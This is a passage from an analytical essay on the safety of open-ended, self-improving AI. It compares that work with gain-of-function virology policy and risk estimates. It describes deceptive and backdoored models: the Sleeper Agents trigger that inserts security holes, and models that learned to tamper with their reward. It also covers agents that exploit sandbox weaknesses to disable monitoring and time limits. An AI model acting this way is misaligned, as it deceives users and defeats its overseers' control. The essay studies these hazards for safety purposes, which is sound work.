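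It explains the alignment side less well, because alignment researchers have never needed a working system before worrying about one. For example, the newsletter issue that covered Clune's paper also summarized a puzzle about whether an agent should cross a bridge that a troll will blow up if the agent's reasoning is inconsistent. Researchers studied this puzzle without waiting for capable robots.

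Some alignment researchers had probably considered evolution as a route to general AI and thought it unlikely. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* disputes the idea that an outer search will do the real design work and produce a system that people don't understand. It still allows for an outer search that adjusts a few settings in an algorithm people wrote. According to a related comment, an outer search couldn't feasibly supply enough information to design such an inscrutable system from scratch. Someone who believes this would be giving AI-generating algorithms a low priority deliberately, rather than through oversight.

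The objection applies only partly to newer systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model that has already learned a great deal from people proposes changes to the agent's code, so the search doesn't have to start from scratch. People can also read that code, though not the reasoning inside the language model. Even if the original argument is sound, it is a poor reason to ignore systems like these.

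The two communities also had different methods and readers. Lehman wrote partly to draw evolutionary-computing researchers' attention to safety, and noted that most safety work used other kinds of machine learning. In a discussion of Clune's paper, one reader knew the author only as "an individual from Uber" and asked whether anyone else had written about the idea. Another pointed to a similar proposal from DeepMind.

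Ideas did cross over, however, and not only through Lehman. Zhang and colleagues' program OMNI used a language model to decide which tasks were interesting, and a short appendix to their paper discusses the tension between open-endedness and safety. They suggest updating how the program makes these decisions with human feedback, much as developers do with chatbots, or with feedback from another AI that could help it avoid dangerous tasks. Both proposals borrow directly from alignment research, though the researchers leave open how well they would work. By 2026 a paper about the safety of open-ended agents could appear at ICML, so separate venues no longer explain much.

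The remaining possibility, which Shah raised in 2019, is that alignment researchers were already working on open-ended learning under other names. This seems to explain more than the other possibilities, at least for theory. Research on inner misalignment covers agents whose goals drift from their incentives. Work on multi-agent risk covers systems that are safe separately but harmful together, which Sheth and colleagues list as a problem for open-ended AI. Research on automated AI development covers much of what companies now mean by self-improvement. These topics don't cover how to keep a safety judgment up to date during a long search that keeps old products, builds on them and changes the conditions under which people first approved them.

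### Does neglect make the work a priority?

People who try to do as much good as possible often compare problems by importance, tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and neglectedness (how few people already work on them). Neglectedness matters because early researchers can take the easiest and most valuable projects.

As a rough illustration, suppose that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, so that each doubling of a field is worth the same amount. If $I$ stands for importance, $T$ for tractability and $n$ for the number of people already at work, one more person adds about

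$$\frac{I\,T}{n}.$$

Neglect can only multiply the value of the work, so if the problem is unimportant or hopeless, that value stays near zero however small $n$ is.

The count also has to include researchers who describe their work in other terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 researchers say they study the safety of open-ended AI, while 190 work on inner misalignment, multi-agent risk and automated research, and half of what the second group learns also applies to open-ended systems. The field then has the equivalent of about 100 researchers, and a newcomer adds a twentieth of what a count of 5 suggests. Someone who searches for a phrase and finds few papers can easily undercount in this way.

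A newcomer can do better by working on the part that other fields leave out. Studies of self-evolving agents suggest this part is tractable, since small teams have found causes of drift and some partial remedies. Its importance is harder to establish because it depends on whether long-running searches become a major part of AI development, which they don't yet seem to be.

An opponent of open-endedness research could accept all of this and still recommend that safety researchers stay away, because accidental capability progress, which Christiano thought negligible in AI as a whole, is proportionally larger in a small field. Prominent safety researchers might also attract students and money to a method that would otherwise have remained obscure. On this view, leaving open-ended learning out of alignment agendas could be a sensible policy, even if nobody adopted it deliberately.

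This argument was stronger in 2019 than it is now. Silence can keep a method obscure only while few people know about it, and investors have since put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company that advertises open-ended self-improvement. The argument also fails to distinguish the small group of people who make open-ended search more capable from the small group who study how it fails. Someone who tests a published system for outdated safety judgments joins the second group and adds little to the first, so the small size of the capability field is no reason for them to stay out.

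## The comparison with gain-of-function research

Testing a published system adds little danger, but answering some safety questions may require building a dangerous system that doesn't exist yet. Biologists have argued since 2011 about when creating a hazard to study it is justified. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties, and most of it is harmless. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or deadly, usually to learn how those changes might occur naturally.

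### How the United States has tried to regulate it

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people confirmed to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories wanted to find the genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals, so that health officials could watch for them. They used ferrets, which virologists consider the best animal model of human flu. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam announced at a conference in Malta that he had passed the virus repeatedly through ferrets until it spread between them naturally (Doherty and Thomas, 2012, *Dangerous for ferrets*). Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratory in Wisconsin had similar findings.

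A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself and backed full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the later policies up to 2024.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| January 2012 | 39 flu researchers pause such work on H5N1 for 60 days, and the pause lasts a year |
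| February 2013 | The health department sets criteria for funding these H5N1 experiments |
| October 2014 | The White House pauses funding for work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
| 2017 | A new review framework lets the health department resume funding |
| May 2024 | A broader policy replaces the earlier ones, to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | President Trump's executive order suspends federal funding and calls for a stricter policy |
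| July 2026 | The new policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of result |

Laboratory accidents prompted the 2014 pause. Government laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an engineered pathogen, but they showed that even leading laboratories make serious mistakes.

The 2013 criteria included a rule, which Epstein calls "No Blue Sky", that researchers could make a dangerous virus only if nature could also produce it. Otherwise the experiment would create the threat it was meant to prepare for. The 2017 framework kept a version of this rule, requiring the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The 2024 policy dropped it, which Epstein considers a serious mistake.

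Under the 2017 framework, the health department evaluated only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded just the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogen the framework covers. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the work was not being reviewed.

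In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) stopped relying on case-by-case review for the most dangerous work. Its new policy bans federal funding for research likely to have effects such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if serious harm to society could result. An independent body will review borderline projects. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review. The guidance was due in mid-November, but it is unclear whether the agencies met that deadline. The policy doesn't cover privately funded research at institutions that take no federal money, and it mostly doesn't restrict purely computational work, though a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

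Scientists disagree about the effects of US restrictions on gain-of-function research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the 2025 order halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

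### Two estimates of the danger

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the funding pause and estimated the danger of a year's work on a transmissible, virulent flu virus in one high-containment laboratory:

$$\text{expected deaths} = P(\text{infection}) \times P(\text{global spread}) \times \text{deaths in a pandemic}.$$

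US laboratories working with dangerous agents reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at this level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In models, an infected worker has a 5–60% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01–0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

To estimate the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed the virus would infect 24–38% of seven billion people and kill 1–60% of those infected. Those assumptions give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although the article prints 2 million to 1.4 billion. Their final estimate was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, averaged over many years in which nobody would die and a very few with a pandemic.

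Fouchier replied a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He calculated that an infection in his own laboratory would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. He began with the same US records and lowered the risk estimate step by step.

| Reason for a lower risk | Reduction | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None of the recorded infections was viral, and only ten people have access | About 14-fold | US records |
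| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10-fold | Assumed |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3-fold | Studies of the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5-fold | Studies of treatment |
| Vaccinated and treated people shed less virus | 100-fold | Assumed, citing studies |
| Quarantine after any exposure | 100-fold | Laboratory policy |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold | Assumed, citing ferret experiments |

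Together these steps reduce the risk about 40-million-fold. Fouchier also thought a pandemic would kill far fewer people than Lipsitch and Inglesby had assumed, partly because official H5N1 figures miss mild cases.

The records are only weak evidence for a much lower infection rate. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, point out that zero infections in $n$ laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to $3/n$. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% they had used. They add that high-containment laboratories in several other countries have had accidental infections, and that laboratories often fail to report them.

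Fouchier's calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. Fouchier thought an unnoticed exposure unlikely because his laboratory monitors its equipment closely, but Rozell (2015), in *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research*, cites a study that estimated the chance of an undetected escape at 5–15%. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, drugs and quarantine together would reduce the risk about 10-fold instead of 500-fold. The estimate would then be once in roughly 650 million years. That risk is still tiny, so most of the disagreement comes from the other assumptions.

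The two estimates also differ in that Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of many laboratories, while Fouchier described a single, unusually careful one. A government writing rules for every laboratory should give more weight to the general record. Nobody should take a figure like 33 billion years literally, because the chance that the calculation omits some way for the virus to get out, such as theft by an employee, must be far higher than the chance of escape it arrives at.

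### Would a safer experiment do?

*Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) proposes a test that depends less on exact risk estimates. The Nuremberg Code, a founding document of medical research ethics, allows risky experiments on people only if the benefits are "unprocurable by other methods". The paper argues that experiments that endanger the public should meet the same condition.

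Lipsitch and Galvani list safer ways to study how flu adapts to people. Researchers can test single viral proteins or viruses that can't reproduce, compare the genes of bird and human strains, or alter seasonal strains to which people already have some immunity. Lipsitch and Galvani think these methods would also be more informative, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When researchers put mutations from the ferret experiments into more recent H5N1 strains, the mutations no longer helped the virus bind to human cells.

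The result of the test depends on how broadly one states the aim. The 2013 criteria tested whether a safer method could answer "the same scientific question". If the question is whether H5N1 can become transmissible between ferrets, only making such a virus can prove it, and some supporters considered that proof the research's most valuable result. Lipsitch and Galvani ask instead whether a safer method could bring the same benefit to public health. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) makes the related criticism that the later framework overlooks how different experiments can serve the same values.

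The broader question is the better one, because the public bears the risk for the sake of the benefit, not for the sake of a particular experiment. Lipsitch and Inglesby add that the comparison should include whatever else the money could buy. If $B$ and $R$ are the benefit and risk of the dangerous experiment, and $B'$ and $R'$ those of the best alternative, the experiment is worthwhile only if

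$$B - B' > R - R'.$$

Safer research also brings benefits nobody can foresee, so these benefits are no reason to prefer dangerous research, though people often cite them to defend it.

### Model organisms of misalignment

AI safety researchers also create hazards on purpose. A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers give an undesirable trait so that they can study it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) argued for such work on the grounds that the field had almost no strong evidence about the failures it feared most, such as a model that behaves well in training only to get deployed and then pursue something else. Without an example to study, researchers can't find out how such a trait arises or whether a proposed fix removes it.

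In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger compares the approach to studying a disease in mice. He also suggests using model organisms to test safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. If a model with a planted flaw would pass a safety case, something is wrong with the argument.

AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) discusses two Anthropic papers that took this approach. *Sleeper Agents* trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* rewarded models for gaming a series of tasks, and in a small fraction of later attempts the models went on to tamper with the reward itself. In later comments on *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader called this type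 of experiment very fruitful, while another doubted that the early versions showed much about how AI would behave outside the laboratory.

This is gain-of-function research, since researchers give a system a harmful property it didn't have. One online critic compared it to preparing for nuclear proliferation by testing atomic bombs. But a harmful aim is dangerous only in a system that can act on it. The models in *Sleeper Agents* could sabotage code that somebody chose to use, but they couldn't spread or resist deletion. The sensible precautions are to plant a narrow flaw in a model too weak to do great damage, and never to deploy it. The comparison with bombs would be fair if researchers planned to make the most capable available model deceptive and then let it act on the internet.

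Researchers who build a model organism choose its flaw and so know what to look for, whereas an open-ended search produces flaws that nobody chose. Fouchier's work was closer to open-ended search, because he passed a virus through one ferret after another and selection determined which mutations spread. But even he was looking for a particular trait and knew to test for it.

### Comparing the features

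There seems to be no detailed published comparison between gain-of-function research and open-ended or self-improving AI, so this analysis is original. The table compares an enhanced flu virus with two AI systems. One is a small open-ended search in a toy world, such as POET with its obstacle courses. The other is a coding agent that rewrites itself, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but runs on one of the best models of late 2026.

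| Question | Enhanced flu virus | Toy world | Capable self-rewriting agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can it spread by itself? | Yes, if it infects people as it does ferrets | No | Possibly, if it can reach other computers |
| Can people contain and delete it? | Only before it escapes | Yes | Yes, while they know where every copy is |
| Is it dangerous at small scale? | Yes, one infected worker may be enough | No | Yes, if the underlying model is capable enough |
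| Do the results leak as know-how? | Yes, but using them takes a laboratory | Yes, and others can scale up the method | Yes, and the code may work at once |
| Is there a profit motive? | Weak | Weak | Very strong |
| Is there an independent reviewer? | For some federally funded work | Rarely, and a run hardly needs one | Mostly when the developer invites one |

The toy world is far safer than the virus. Its walkers would be useless outside the simulation, and someone can stop the program if something goes wrong. The remaining concern is capability spillover, which a sandbox doesn't prevent.

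The self-rewriting agent resembles the virus more closely, though unlike the virus it needs expensive chips to run on, and their owner can switch them off. But an agent can also look for weaknesses in its container, which a virus can't do. That makes it especially unwise to multiply together the risk reductions from separate safeguards, as Fouchier did. If an agent takes over the computer that runs its sandbox, it may disable the time limit and the monitoring as well. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got past more than one barrier.

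In one respect, AI hazards are easier to study cautiously than viruses. Researchers can run the same self-rewriting program on a weak model first, then on a stronger one, and stop at any point. Virologists have partial equivalents, such as viruses that can't reproduce, but they can't reduce the danger of a whole transmissible virus as easily.

Fouchier defended his work partly by arguing that nature is much more likely than a laboratory to start the next pandemic. AI has no such natural risk. The nearest equivalent is the argument that a rival will build the system anyway, which makes "No Blue Sky" harder to apply. Studying bird flu in a laboratory doesn't make it evolve faster in nature, but rival developers may well speed up if they read the results or fear falling behind. A researcher who says "someone will build this soon" should therefore have evidence that someone is already building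 it.

The profit motive matters most for policy. American rules on pathogen research work mainly through federal funding, and a ban on that funding wouldn't stop a privately funded company such as Recursive. A government that copied these rules would mostly restrict university researchers, who are more likely to run small systems, and would leave alone the companies with the most capable systems.

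### When it would be justified to build a system in order to study it

The biological debate and the differences above suggest five conditions for anyone who wants to build a new hazardous system for the sake of safety. They do not apply to someone who tests an existing one.

**The researchers choose a safety question in advance.** They should also say what they or others would do differently depending on the answer. Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no discernible effect of the ferret experiments on governments' preparations for H5N1. Curiosity about what will emerge is a good reason to run a toy world but a poor reason to run a capable agent. Researchers can still explore under this condition by looking for unknown failures in models that already exist.

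**No safer substitute would bring the same safety benefit.** The substitutes resemble those on Lipsitch and Galvani's list. Just as virologists can study one protein, AI researchers can study one component, such as an archive with deliberately outdated scores. They can also use a published system, an older model or programs that work only on a simulated computer. Even if none of these would do, researchers should create the hazard only if others are likely to create it soon.

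**The system's capability stays below a set level.** Researchers should measure it repeatedly, because a self-improving system can pass the limit during a run. Under a grant for coronavirus research in Wuhan, the US National Institutes of Health required the laboratory to stop and report if an engineered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original, according to Epstein. An AI project could adopt a similar rule and stop automatically when an agent reaches a set score on a test of hacking or self-copying. Such a rule relies on honest reporting and on tests that the agent can't manipulate, so researchers should set the limit well below the level they fear.

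Limits are harder to set for abilities that nobody has anticipated. Some virologists raised the same objection to rules about what an experiment might "reasonably" produce, arguing that if they knew the result they wouldn't need the experiment. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project in order to learn whether it should have started. The test in the 2024 policy was whether experts would expect a dangerous result with more than a trivial likelihood. That test suits a virus with known relatives better than a search meant to surprise experts. For open-ended systems, it would be safer to limit what the agents can reach and how capable the underlying model is.

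**People with no stake in the project review it before it starts.** Fouchier knew his laboratory better than any outsider could, but he was also assessing his own research. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) calls for reviews to be published in advance and approved at a high level. Only four projects reached the reviewers in seven years, so someone also has to check which projects never do. The 2026 policy lets its review body audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work isn't potentially dangerous. Reviewers of AI research could audit similar declarations.

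Reviewers should exempt toy worlds from review. A vague rule requiring a committee to review every evolutionary program would repeat the mistake critics see in the suspension of tuberculosis projects, and it would leave reviewers less time for dangerous systems.

**The researchers plan what to publish before they have results.** In 2011, the advisory board saw the bird flu papers only after the experiments were over, when it could do little except argue about details. For an AI system, the plan might be to publish the failures, how often they occurred and what fixed them, but to withhold changes that mainly make the agent more capable. The researchers should also assume that users will upgrade the model inside any released code.

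A small open-ended search in a toy world would easily meet these conditions, unless its method is itself a major advance. Most of the experiments on safety drift would also meet them. A self-rewriting agent that runs on a leading model would usually fail, because it would exceed any cautious capability limit and because a weaker system could answer many of the same questions.

This justification does not cover Recursive's main project. The company may learn a lot about safety, but it is building self-improving AI in order to use it, and would still want to build it if there were nothing left to learn about the danger. It has to justify the project by the technology's benefits and by the claim that others would build it anyway.
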